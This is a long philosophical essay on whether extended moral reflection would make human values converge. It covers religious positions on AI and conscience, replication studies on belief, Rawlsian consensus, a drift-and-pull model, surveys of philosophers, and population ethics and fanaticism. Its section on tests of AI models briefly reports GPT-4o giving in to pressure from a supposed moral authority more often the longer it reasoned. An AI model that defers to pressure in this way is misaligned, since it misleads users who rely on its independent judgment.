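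In a story from the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer is outvoted on whether an oven is ritually pure. He calls on a series of miracles to prove that he is right, and finally a voice from heaven agrees with him. Rabbi Joshua answers that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. The sages take the Torah's authority as given and argue freely about its meaning, but they don't let even a voice from heaven settle the argument. They therefore seem unlikely to defer to a superintelligence.

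### Machines and conscience

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two Vatican departments, is the fullest religious statement on whether machines can make moral judgments. It supports using AI to help with complex problems and makes two separate claims about AI's limits.

One claim is about AI's ability. According to the note, AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" because human judgment develops through living in a body and among other people. A person can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and no device that works only with data has such experiences. The word "currently" leaves this claim open to refutation as AI improves.

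The other claim is that only a human being is a moral agent, who acts freely, answers for the consequences and follows the voice of conscience. Because this claim is about status, no test of an AI's performance could refute it. Even if an AI gave wiser advice than any confessor, the Vatican could still hold that a person must make the decision and take responsibility for it. That rules out Adelstein's handoff but permits the adviser's role MacAskill described in 2018, though the note also warns against depending too heavily on AI in making decisions.

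*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI, begins with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city. The Pope describes Catholic social teaching as "a shared discernment", which suggests that the teaching can develop. He also contrasts transhumanism and posthumanism with what he calls the authentic "more than human", which comes through grace. A believer who accepts this contrast has a reason to distrust any reflection that requires people to redesign themselves first.

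American evangelicals took a similar position on status earlier. In 2019 the Southern Baptists' public policy arm published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which denies that people should ever assign moral agency to technology. That same year Daniel Nevins, a Conservative rabbi, wrote a legal opinion on whether autonomous systems may make life-or-death decisions and whether a robot could fulfil a religious commandment. He treated both as questions for Jewish legal argument.

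Muslim and Jewish leaders joined Catholics in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2023. The document asks for transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The signatories could agree on how companies should build AI even if they disagreed about what a conscience is.

### Whether analytic thinking weakens belief

Believers might fear that careful thought will dissolve their faith, regardless of anyone's intentions. A famous experiment in Gervais and Norenzayan's *Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief* (2012) seemed to support this fear. The researchers showed 57 Canadian students a picture of either Rodin's *The Thinker* or an ancient statue of a discus thrower, then asked them to rate their belief in God from 0 to 100. Those who saw *The Thinker* averaged about 41, and the others about 62.

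Sanchez and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 941 people and found little or no effect. Camerer and colleagues (2018) also failed to reproduce the result when they repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Gervais has since said that the original study was silly in hindsight.

The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that people who do well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer tend to be slightly less religious. Pennycook and colleagues (2016) combined 31 studies and found a correlation of −0.18, which means that puzzle scores account for about 3% of the variation in belief. The link also varies by country. Gervais and colleagues (2018) tested 3,461 people in 13 countries and found a clear link in only three.

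Upbringing seems to matter more to religious disbelief than reflective thinking does. In *The Origins of Religious Disbelief* (2021), Gervais, Najle and Caluori surveyed 1,417 Americans. The best predictor of disbelief was having seen few people act on their faith while growing up, for example by making sacrifices for it. A reflective style of thinking was a much weaker predictor.

Solving puzzles differs from moral reflection, and none of these studies followed people through years of moral reflection. Still, they suggest that social change threatens religious belief more than argument does. Forethought cites the World Values Survey's finding that societies tend to move from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values as they industrialise. If children learn faith mainly by watching adults practise it, as Oakeshott would have expected, a long reflection could weaken religion without refuting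 it, by filling people's lives with other things.

### Everyone within a chosen framework

Liberals can reply that nobody has to reflect like a secular philosopher. Catholics can practise discernment and Muslim jurists can practise ijtihad, as long as they all agree on fair rules for living together. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls called this an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because faith must be free, and an atheist because nobody knows enough to impose a creed. Rawls did not expect free discussion to end their deeper disagreement.

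This answers much of the worry about revelation, since it lets believers keep their premises. It answers communitarians less well, because they deny that people choose their frameworks. MacIntyre wrote that "I am born with a past", and thought that people who cut themselves off from it deform their present relationships. Anyone who describes a faith as one option that its members happen to have picked is already describing it as a liberal would.

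The difficulty becomes practical when children are involved. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County* (1987), parents in Tennessee objected to schoolbooks that exposed their children to other beliefs. A US appeals court ruled for the school because the school had not required the children to affirm or deny any belief, but the parents had objected to the exposure itself. An AI that discussed ethics with every child at any hour would expose children to other beliefs far more than a schoolbook does.

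The fixed parts of a framework can also change for reasons that have little to do with reflection. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which had treated polygamy as a defining practice. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, its president reported a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. An outsider may see this as surrender and a Mormon as divine guidance, but either way it followed outside pressure. Promising communities that they may reflect in their own way therefore does little for them unless something also protects them from stronger neighbours.

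Some decisions also need a single answer. A charter for space either lets owners create minds that can suffer or it doesn't. A Thomist who denies that machines can have souls and a utilitarian who counts their pain might both reflect carefully for a century and still disagree as much as before. Rawls wanted citizens to settle basic constitutional questions with reasons that others could reasonably accept. He later allowed religious arguments too, if people also gave public reasons in due course. Believers whose real reason is revelation must then win the argument on somebody else's terms. MacIntyre would call those the terms of the liberal tradition, but he offered no neutral way for believers and unbelievers to make the decisions they must make together.

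### Delay without open-ended reflection

A religion can consistently support delaying lock-in while rejecting open-ended reflection. Suppose the Catholic Church, like the invented group earlier, gave a value of 100 to a future permanently shaped by its own values and 5 to one shaped by its rivals'. The Church has about 1.4 billion members, roughly 17% of humanity. If that were its chance of winning a contest to lock in values, the contest would be worth 0.17 × 100 + 0.83 × 5, or about 21. If the Church expected open-ended reflection to dissolve the faith, and so valued it at only 15, it would prefer the contest. But if it valued a simple delay, in which nobody tried to change anyone's values, at 30, it would prefer the delay to both.

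The figures of 15 and 30 are also invented, and the second would vary widely between communities. People's values keep changing during a delay even if nobody organises any reflection. A community that is losing its young people will lose by waiting, while one with large families and few people leaving may expect to be stronger later.

Believers also have reasons to want delay that don't depend on how likely their views are to prevail. The Vatican warns against the concentration of power over AI in a few companies. Catholic teaching also includes subsidiarity, the principle that larger institutions should not take over what smaller communities can do for themselves. A permanent charter for the galaxies would violate this principle. Someone who expects God to end history might add that no government should try to settle the future permanently.

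Such believers would probably still want some questions closed. They might ask for a charter with a fixed core, like Germany's Basic Law, which legislators can amend in most respects but not in its commitment to human dignity. But different communities would want different cores. One would entrench the protection of embryos and another a woman's right to end a pregnancy, and no charter can contain both. Many more would accept a core as general as "human dignity", but later generations could reinterpret dignity until it allowed almost anything, which is what the believers wanted the core to prevent.

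## Whether reflection brings moral views together

Moral convergence happens when people with different starting values arrive at the same values after reflection. For example, two communities that would write opposite rules on abortion into a permanent charter today might agree after a century of honest thought, or they might only understand their disagreement better.

Suppose three moral views have 50%, 30% and 20% of the influence over a society's future. If everyone reflects and reaches the same conclusion, they can all treat their change of mind as a discovery, as astronomers did when they stopped believing that the sun circles the earth. If the shares instead become 20%, 30% and 50%, reflection has moved influence from the first view to the third, and the people who still hold the first view have lost out.

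Convergence would also make it less important who is in charge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, reports that a surprising number of early readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and bringing it about. For that to happen, people with power would have to converge on the right view and care enough to act on it.

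### Reasons to expect agreement

People with very different worldviews already want many of the same things, such as health, wealth and control over their own lives. Many of their disagreements are partly about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Better information and clearer thinking should settle both kinds.

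History is also somewhat encouraging. Over the past few centuries, opinion in much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy and equal rights for women. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three main moral theories select the same principles. Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for principles whose general acceptance would make things go best. Parfit described their defenders as "climbing the same mountain on different sides". He also expected people to reach similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were free of distorting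 influences.

Many Kantians reject Parfit's version of their theory. Even if he is right about all three theories, people can accept his principles and still disagree about what it means for things to go best, as totalists and critical-level theorists would. Parfit spent decades looking for a satisfactory theory of population ethics without finding one.

Perhaps philosophers have failed to agree because the subject is too hard for them. Bostrom compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it. With advanced AI, each person could run billions of simulated reflections, from different starting points and over millions of years. If human limits are what prevents agreement, this might overcome them.

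### Agreement about means

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would bring moral views together. Their argument starts with goods that nearly everyone wants, such as health. Hedonists, who think that only pleasant experience makes a life go well, value health because illness hurts. People who think that welfare is getting what one wants value it because illness frustrates most plans. Neither group values health for itself. The two groups agree today partly because nobody can yet pursue either view very far. In a civilisation that had cured every disease, hedonists might work towards a uniform bliss in which people hardly wanted anything, and the other group might think such lives worse than ordinary ones.

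Some of the agreement may also come from conformity. People who express unusual moral views risk disapproval and lose chances to cooperate. They may therefore profess common views for convenience, and they or their children may come to believe them. Many countries gave up the slave trade under British pressure, and Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing World War II.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so moral views that are close now could still move far apart. If two people start at the same spot and each walks 10 metres, they will still be close together whatever directions they chose, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Future people may also redesign their own minds and consult AI advisers with different training and personalities, which would create many more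 ways for their views to diverge.

The disagreements that remain after reflection could matter more than all the agreement. People with different moral views might agree on many improvements, such as curing easily treatable diseases and ending extreme poverty, but then reach a point where the next step towards one view's ideal rules out the other's. Moorhouse and MacAskill think only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so on their assumptions even a small remaining disagreement could mean losing most of the value the future could have.

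### What history can show

The spread of liberal values is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who call it progress grew up with those values. Judging the past by present values makes any change toward those values look like an improvement.

The trend may also have been an accident. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may instead have spread because they suited industrial economies, which needed educated and mobile workers. That cause would disappear if human labour no longer had economic value.

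Jeremy Bentham is an awkward case for these explanations. By the early 19th century he had argued for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and, in an unpublished essay, the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. He also took animal suffering seriously. He held these views well before most of his society did, and he derived many of them from a single principle, which suggests that argument helped him reach them. But people remember Bentham's foresight because they agree with him. Nobody checks how often the arguments of other confident reformers led to conclusions that later generations rejected.

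Even real progress might not continue. Groups such as slaves, workers and women won rights partly by protesting, striking and persuading others, but this won't work for every group. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of these things. Designers could make digital minds that never complain, and people who never come to exist can't object to not existing.

A utilitarian could also point to moral decline, and Forethought gives the example of shrinking families. If the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Totalists, who want the greatest total wellbeing, would see the absence of these people as an enormous loss, one that most people who praise moral progress have never taken into account.

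### If there is a moral truth, and if there isn't

Moral realism makes it easier to see why people might agree, since they would all be looking for the same truth. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that truth to be strange and far from what people already want to do. On one theory of moral judgment, nobody can sincerely believe that an act is wrong without feeling some reluctance to do it. People might then avoid learning moral truths that would require too much sacrifice, as they avoid lectures on how much to give to charity. On the rival theory, people can believe that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it, so everyone could know the truth and ignore it.

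Greater wealth might help, because people who already have everything they want for themselves can spend the rest on others. But billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. This is only a rough guide to how people would behave in a much richer world, but it doesn't suggest that wealth automatically makes people generous.

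The claim that the moral truth would seem strange to us is a guess. If the truth is close to common sense, people could find it and act on it without much difficulty. The history of moral error gives some reason to doubt that it is so close, since many past societies would have found today's moral opinions strange.

If moral realism is false, people may still improve their values by their own standards, but nothing guarantees that they will end up with the same values. Two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to decide which experiences are best, including some no human has ever had, and which physical systems have experiences. Better science could help with the second question, but an anti-realist has no independent fact to appeal to on the first. People who aren't utilitarians have further choices to make, such as how to weigh knowledge against pleasure, or whether a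 simple theory should override a strong intuition.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to about 10% in response to the arguments in this debate, then settled on 5% to 10% after closer study. His hope rests mostly on people with different values making deals, since he and Moorhouse think full agreement is unlikely.

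### A model of drift and pull

Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as an at least partly random walk through a space of moral views. The simplest exact version has one dimension. Two people start at the same point, and at every step each of them moves by a random amount with an average of zero and a variance of 1, independently of the other. After n steps each person's position has a variance of n, so the gap between them has a variance of 2n. The typical gap (strictly, the root mean square) is

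√(2n)

which is about 14 after 100 steps. The gap grows without limit, although more and more slowly.

Now suppose that something also draws both people towards a shared point. Before each random move, they go 10% of the way back to it. That shrinks the gap to 0.9 of its size and its variance v to 0.81 of its size, and the two random moves then add 2:

next v = 0.81 × v + 2

The variance stops growing when v = 2/0.19, or about 10.5, so the typical gap levels off near 3.2. With a pull of only 1%, the typical gap levels off near 10.

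| Steps of reflection | Typical gap with no pull | With a 1% pull | With a 10% pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 14 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10 | 3.2 |

After 10 steps, a weak pull is almost impossible to distinguish from no pull, but after 10,000 it makes a 14-fold difference. If humanity has taken only a few steps so far, its record could look much the same whether or not a weak pull exists. This counts against both confident optimists and confident pessimists.

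People actually start with different values. If two people begin 20 units apart, random steps alone don't bring them closer on average. With a 10% pull, only about 2 units of the original difference remain after 22 steps. But a pull is not enough for exact agreement. If two views count as the same only when they are within 0.1 of each other, and the steps follow a normal distribution, the people in the last column agree about 2.5% of the time. They would agree more often if their random steps shrank as they corrected their mistakes, but the model leaves this out.

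The pull must also be towards the same point. If two people's traditions draw them to points 50 units apart, they will end up about 50 units apart however long they think.

People can also stay close without any pull. If everyone consults the same AI adviser, their random steps will be similar. With a correlation of 0.9 between the steps, the typical gap between two people after 100 steps is 4.5 instead of 14, even though both may have moved far from where they started. Agreement among people who share an adviser is therefore weak evidence that they have found anything.

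### Where a pull could come from

For a realist, the obvious reason to expect moral views to converge is that reflection leads people towards the truth. The arguments for the correct view may be better, so people who think for longer are more likely to accept it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention the possibility that having a good experience reveals that it is good, so anyone who had one would tend to recognise its value.

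Human nature might also bring moral views together. Natural selection gave people many of the same concerns, such as care for their children and resentment of cheats, and reflection might lead them back to these. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine arguments that an evolutionary origin undermines the values it explains. They adapt an example in which someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill. The belief might still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. Similarly, if evolution favoured values that helped people reproduce, whether or not those values were correct, people could agree for reasons unrelated to moral truth.

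Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are controversial. The philosopher Sharon Street accepts a version of them but denies that moral truths are independent of people's attitudes. On her view, moral facts depend on what a certain procedure would construct from those attitudes. Creatures with a different evolutionary history could then have different moral facts, and agreement among humans would be about human morality.

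So if humans converged, both a realist and Street could explain it. Convergence among humans, aliens and AIs with unrelated origins would favour the realist. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are too vague to lead people to the same narrow target. They therefore expect either very broad convergence, including many aliens and AIs, or almost none.

### Whether a person has one destination

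If nothing draws reflection toward particular moral views, the same person could reflect twice from the same starting point and reach views that differ from each other as much as from a stranger's. Gloor thinks something like this may be true of many people. He calls a person's values "under-defined" if the person's beliefs and psychology don't single out one set of values as theirs.

Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment and a strategy. The environment is what the person reflecting has to work with, such as AI assistants, experiments and time. The strategy is how they use it, including which questions they ask and when they stop. Someone with an open-minded strategy avoids forming convictions early, while someone with a conservative one protects the convictions they already have. Both strategies involve many judgment calls, and small differences in these could change the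 result.

Gloor draws a comparison with athletic fitness. A person may train for years to become as fit as possible, then discover that the ideal body for a marathon isn't the ideal body for a 100-metre sprint. Studying fitness further won't show which one they were really aiming for. Someone who wants to do the most good for others may be in the same position. Some people will find one account of the good compelling, and others will remain undecided. Gloor doesn't think this has to be a problem, unless a person has put off forming convictions because they believed there was an answer to discover.

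The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has similar doubts about idealised values. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its favourite world, in which light bounces between tiny machines in patterns that compute something he can't understand. The being tells him that this something is a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and the being replies that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree with the being if he went through the process that produced it, but he would also agree with the results of many kinds of brainwashing if he went through those.

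It is hard to say what makes a process of reflection ideal without assuming the answer, and requiring full information doesn't settle the question. Carlsmith supposes that a certain novel contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about this novel has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. If the altruist relies on their present attitudes to decide, reflection can't correct those attitudes, which may conflict with each other anyway. If the altruist relies on their idealised attitudes, the procedure is circular, because identifying those attitudes requires already knowing which process is ideal.

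Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves can give advice but have no automatic authority. At some point people have to choose what to value, and predicting their future choices can't do it for them. He also thinks partial agreement is possible. Hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so reflection could rule out many options even if it never reduced them to one. That would be enough agreement for a charter that banned torture, but not for one that decided what to do with every galaxy.

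If Gloor and Carlsmith are right, the claim that traditionalists would be grateful after reflecting is often neither true nor false, because they would be grateful after some paths of reflection and not after others.

### People who reflect for a living

Professional philosophers have spent more time than most people examining moral arguments. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 of them. Respondents could support more than one theory: 37% supported virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% supported deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% supported consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. The survey also found that 62% leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, and 26% towards anti-realism.

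They agreed more about some practical questions. About 82% thought early abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible. Asked what makes a life go well, 53% chose a list of objective goods, 19% the satisfaction of desires and 13% pleasant experience. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar pattern, with more agreement about what to do now than about ultimate ends. Shared politics may explain some of the practical agreement, since academics in English-speaking countries tend to have similar opinions on such matters.

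Some respondents had answered the same questions in 2009. In that group, most views gained or lost less than two percentage points of support relative to their rivals. Two of the larger changes were in ethics, where virtue ethics gained 4.4 points and consequentialism lost 4.0. These are net figures, so they would show no change if ten people left a theory and ten others joined it. Still, after 11 years of professional argument, the group showed no visible movement towards a single theory.

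This is a limited test. Philosophers may advance their careers by finding new disagreements, and many formed their views before the first survey. Defenders of the long reflection also have in mind far more than a few decades of part-time work by individuals.

Experiments show that some of these judgments are unstable. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which philosophers read moral cases affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they repeated and extended the work with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

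In one case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of it. Participants rated each act from extremely good to extremely bad. Among all participants who saw this pair, 24% of those who read the diversion case first rated the two acts the same, compared with 45% of those who read the pushing case first.

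Specialists in ethics did no better. When the diversion case came first, 26% of them rated the two cases equally, compared with 56% when it came second. Some of them saw a version in which the man falls through a trapdoor. The comparison included only 99 specialists, too few to show that order sways them more than other people, but the results give no sign that expertise reduces the effect.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and took about twice as long as the rest. The order of the cases affected their answers just as much. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that later work has confirmed such effects in philosophers.

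General principles may be steadier. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who read the cases in one order, and 46% of those who read them in the other, endorsed the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. But in the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference chance could easily explain.

In the model of drift, the order of two stories is a source of random steps. The experiments are good evidence that even experts take such steps. But they don't rule out a pull, which might become visible only over years. They also involved only a minute or two of thought, which is hardly the reflection that optimists are counting on.

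### Tests on AI models

AI systems allow a faster test, because researchers can ask the same model a moral question with and without extended reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) did this with five models from different companies and 100 scenarios. Agreement among the models was 0.78 without extended reasoning and 0.79 with it, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

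Agreement did rise on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed at first. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, the average number in agreement went from 5.4 to 6.7. But Madur notes that this gain is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Some improvement was also likely by chance, because these scenarios were chosen for their initial disagreement. And the models must have begun to disagree on some of the other 79, because overall agreement hardly changed. One model used an average of only 33 tokens, or a couple of dozen words, for its reasoning, while another used 2,639.

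Debate produces more agreement, though not always for good reasons. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), pairs of models assigned blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from an internet forum. The pairs agreed at once in 53% to 66% of cases and failed to agree within four rounds in 9% to 17%. Which model changed its verdict depended heavily on the debate format, which has no bearing on who was to blame. When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3% of cases, while its opponents changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 was among the models more likely to yield.

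The models that reached agreement also came to cite more of the same values, so they were doing more than copying each other's verdicts. This may be real persuasion, or a model that adopts a verdict may also adopt the reasons given for it.

More reasoning doesn't reliably make a model's judgment firmer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models, and their verdicts still changed with details such as where the instructions were placed. One model reversed 27% of its verdicts after superficial changes to the question. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), the older model GPT-4o gave in to pressure from a supposed moral authority about 10% of the time without written reasoning, 32% with a sentence or two of it, and 56% with no limit on length. If several models reasoned like this under the same authority, they would converge on whatever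 the authority preferred.

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared 14 models on 27 moral dilemmas and found that reasoning made them more decisive and coherent, but could also take them further from human norms. This counts against expecting humans and AIs to agree, though someone who thinks human norms are mistaken would want to know which way the models moved.

All of these models are weaker than the best ones now in use, and they reasoned for minutes at most. They also learned from much of the same text, so their steps are far from independent. A more direct test would be to train models with clearly different values, let them reflect separately for a long time, and measure whether their values moved closer together.

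### Betting on convergence

People have to decide how much to support reflection before anyone knows whether it makes moral views converge. Someone who expects no convergence might conclude that they can get a good future only by gaining as much power as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people should mostly act as if convergence is broad, because they can achieve more if it is.

They imagine a person with a billionth of the world's power. If moral views don't converge, and this person spends a lifetime becoming 100 times as powerful, the future improves by about one millionth of what it would be worth if the person controlled everything. If views converge broadly, there might be an 80% chance of survival, and the future that follows might be 10% as good as it could be. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then also be worth a millionth of the best possible future,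 and they think a dedicated person can raise it by more than that.

The comparison requires a common scale for value across the two situations, which is hard to find if only one of them has a shared standard of value. MacAskill says he would also care more about the distant future if views converged, but someone else might not.

Gloor's different objection is that someone who has a clear conviction and has understood the alternatives could lose that conviction to a process whose result depends partly on accidents. The loss would matter to them as much as missing a moral truth would matter to a realist. The bet on convergence, like the argument from option value, therefore appeals mostly to people who doubt their own values.

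## Whether long moral reasoning leads to extreme conclusions

Even if people still disagreed about morality after reflection, many of them could end up with views far from common sense. People whose values are close to common sense would then have a reason to fear reflection. How much they should fear it depends on the kind of conclusion it produces.

A moral view is systematic if its verdicts follow from a few principles that apply everywhere, and extreme if those verdicts are far from what most people believe. In decision theory, a view is fanatical if it implies that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any certain modest good. Kant's claim that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding is systematic and extreme, but it is not fanatical because it does not involve tiny chances. A man who kills his sister to restore the family's honour acts on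 a view that is extreme but not systematic. Which views count as extreme also changes over time. Bentham's case for decriminalising homosexual acts was extreme in the 18th century and is ordinary in London today.

### How consistency produces strange conclusions

Most people judge moral questions case by case. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer compares two such judgments. Nearly everyone thinks a passer-by must wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins their clothes, but few think they must give the price of those clothes to save a child abroad. Someone who wants to be consistent looks for a difference between the cases, decides that distance doesn't matter, and adopts the principle that people must prevent very bad things when they can do so without a comparable sacrifice. Under that principle, they must keep giving until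 giving more would hurt them about as much as it helped anyone else. Many people accept each step of this argument but are dismayed by its conclusion.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for this way of thinking in *Future-proof ethics*. He wants to make decisions that will still look right after a great deal of moral progress, and he thinks common sense has a terrible record. Self-interest, fashion and disgust at unfamiliar people distort moral intuitions. Someone who derives everything from a few intuitions can at least examine those few carefully. Karnofsky compares this to physics, where the law of gravitation predicts unfamiliar cases much better than intuitions formed by watching vases fall off desks.

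He combines this demand that ethics be systematic with two principles. "Thin utilitarianism" requires a consistent exchange rate between any two benefits or harms, and "sentientism" holds that every being that can feel pleasure or suffer matters morally. The exchange rates imply that enough tiny benefits can outweigh any large one. If sparing someone a speck of dust in the eye is worth a trillionth of saving a life, then sparing two trillion people a speck is worth more than saving one person. Nobody faces that choice today because Earth has only about eight billion people, but a civilisation spread across the galaxy might.

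Sentientism could have startling consequences much sooner. Roughly 10 quintillion insects are alive. If each one's interests counted for a billionth as much as a person's, insects would together outweigh humanity. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong review three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems. They argue that all three endorse general principles that invite a radical demotion of human interests, but play this down and recommend fairly conservative measures.

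Karnofsky also doesn't always follow his system. He keeps personal rules against deceiving people and breaking his word, and he compromises between the system and common sense. So people who reason their way to an extreme principle don't always act on it. It is less clear that a whole society would show the same restraint after centuries of argument, or with AI advisers whose training rewarded consistency.

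### The repugnant conclusion

Derek Parfit described the most famous example, which he called the repugnant conclusion, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It says that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. Totalists reach this conclusion by adding up welfare. Others can reach it from premises that sound much more modest, as a comparison of three imaginary worlds shows.

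| World | Population and welfare per person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 billion |
| B | 10 billion people at 101, and 1,990 billion at 0.1 | 1,209 billion |
| C | 2,000 billion people at 1 | 2,000 billion |

B seems better than A because everyone in A is better off in B, and the extra people in B have lives just worth living. C seems better than B because it has the same number of people, more welfare and no inequality. If C is better than B and B is better than A, C must be better than A.

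Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of these steps. A critical-level theorist can deny that B is better than A, because the additional lives are below the threshold. But this view has a strange consequence too, because it can rank creating one miserable person above creating ten people whose lives are worth living. With a threshold of 5, creating ten people with a welfare of 3 counts as a loss of 20, while creating one person with a welfare of −10 counts as a loss of only 15.

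The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory of population can satisfy all of a short list of principles that most people find compelling. Every systematic theory therefore has some extreme implication. Twenty-nine philosophers and economists published a joint statement in 2021 that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. A person without a systematic theory can avoid the problem by refusing to rank the three worlds, but a society that settles other galaxies will have to decide how many people should live there.

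### A tiny chance of an enormous good

Suppose a society can either save a million lives for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶. The expected value of the gamble is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10 million lives, ten times as many as the safe option. A society that maximises expected value will take the gamble and almost certainly save nobody.

Fanaticism is the general claim that for any certain good, and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of winning is better than the certain good if its finite prize is large enough. A person can therefore take this one bet without being a fanatic. Expected value theory combined with a linear view implies fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that people should accept fanaticism even if they reject expected value theory.

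Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two charities. One would use a $2,000 donation to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies whether matter in the distant future could run computations that support infinitely many blissful lives, and there is perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ that the donation would bring those lives about. Wilkinson admits his own intuition favours preventing the death, but he thinks intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, mock jurors were as likely to convict when the fingerprint evidence had a one in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million.

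One of his arguments proceeds by small steps. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a version of it. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years, then offers further swaps, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks like a good one. But the probability falls to about half after 693 swaps and to about one in a billion after 20,700. After 50,000 swaps it is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

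Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to weigh small chances of large goods has one of three faults. On a "reckless" theory, a person should give up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a large enough one, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a "timid" theory, a person may refuse a swap that slightly lowers the probability of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes. On the third kind of theory, C can be better than B, and B better than A, without C being better than A.

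Wilkinson's other arguments concern the consequences of refusing the gamble. Someone who prefers one option to another should presumably still prefer it when every payoff doubles. Wilkinson shows that opponents of fanaticism must either give up this principle or accept that, at some point on the scale of probabilities, an astronomical prize is no better than a trivial one that is more likely by an arbitrarily small margin.

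Refusing the gamble can also make a decision depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. A totalist ranks options by the total value of all of history, including events that nobody can change. If the totalist's uncertainty about past happiness is spread widely enough, the gamble is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Even a very cautious person should then prefer the gamble. Yet if they knew exactly how happy the Egyptians had been, they would choose the safe option.

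Wilkinson gives an even odder example involving the Indus Valley civilisation, about which archaeologists have much more to learn. The person prefers the gamble today, but knows that after years of excavation they would prefer the safe option, whatever the archaeologists found. This seems irrational, but the example requires a very wide spread of uncertainty, and Wilkinson allows that people may know enough about the past to rule out such a spread.

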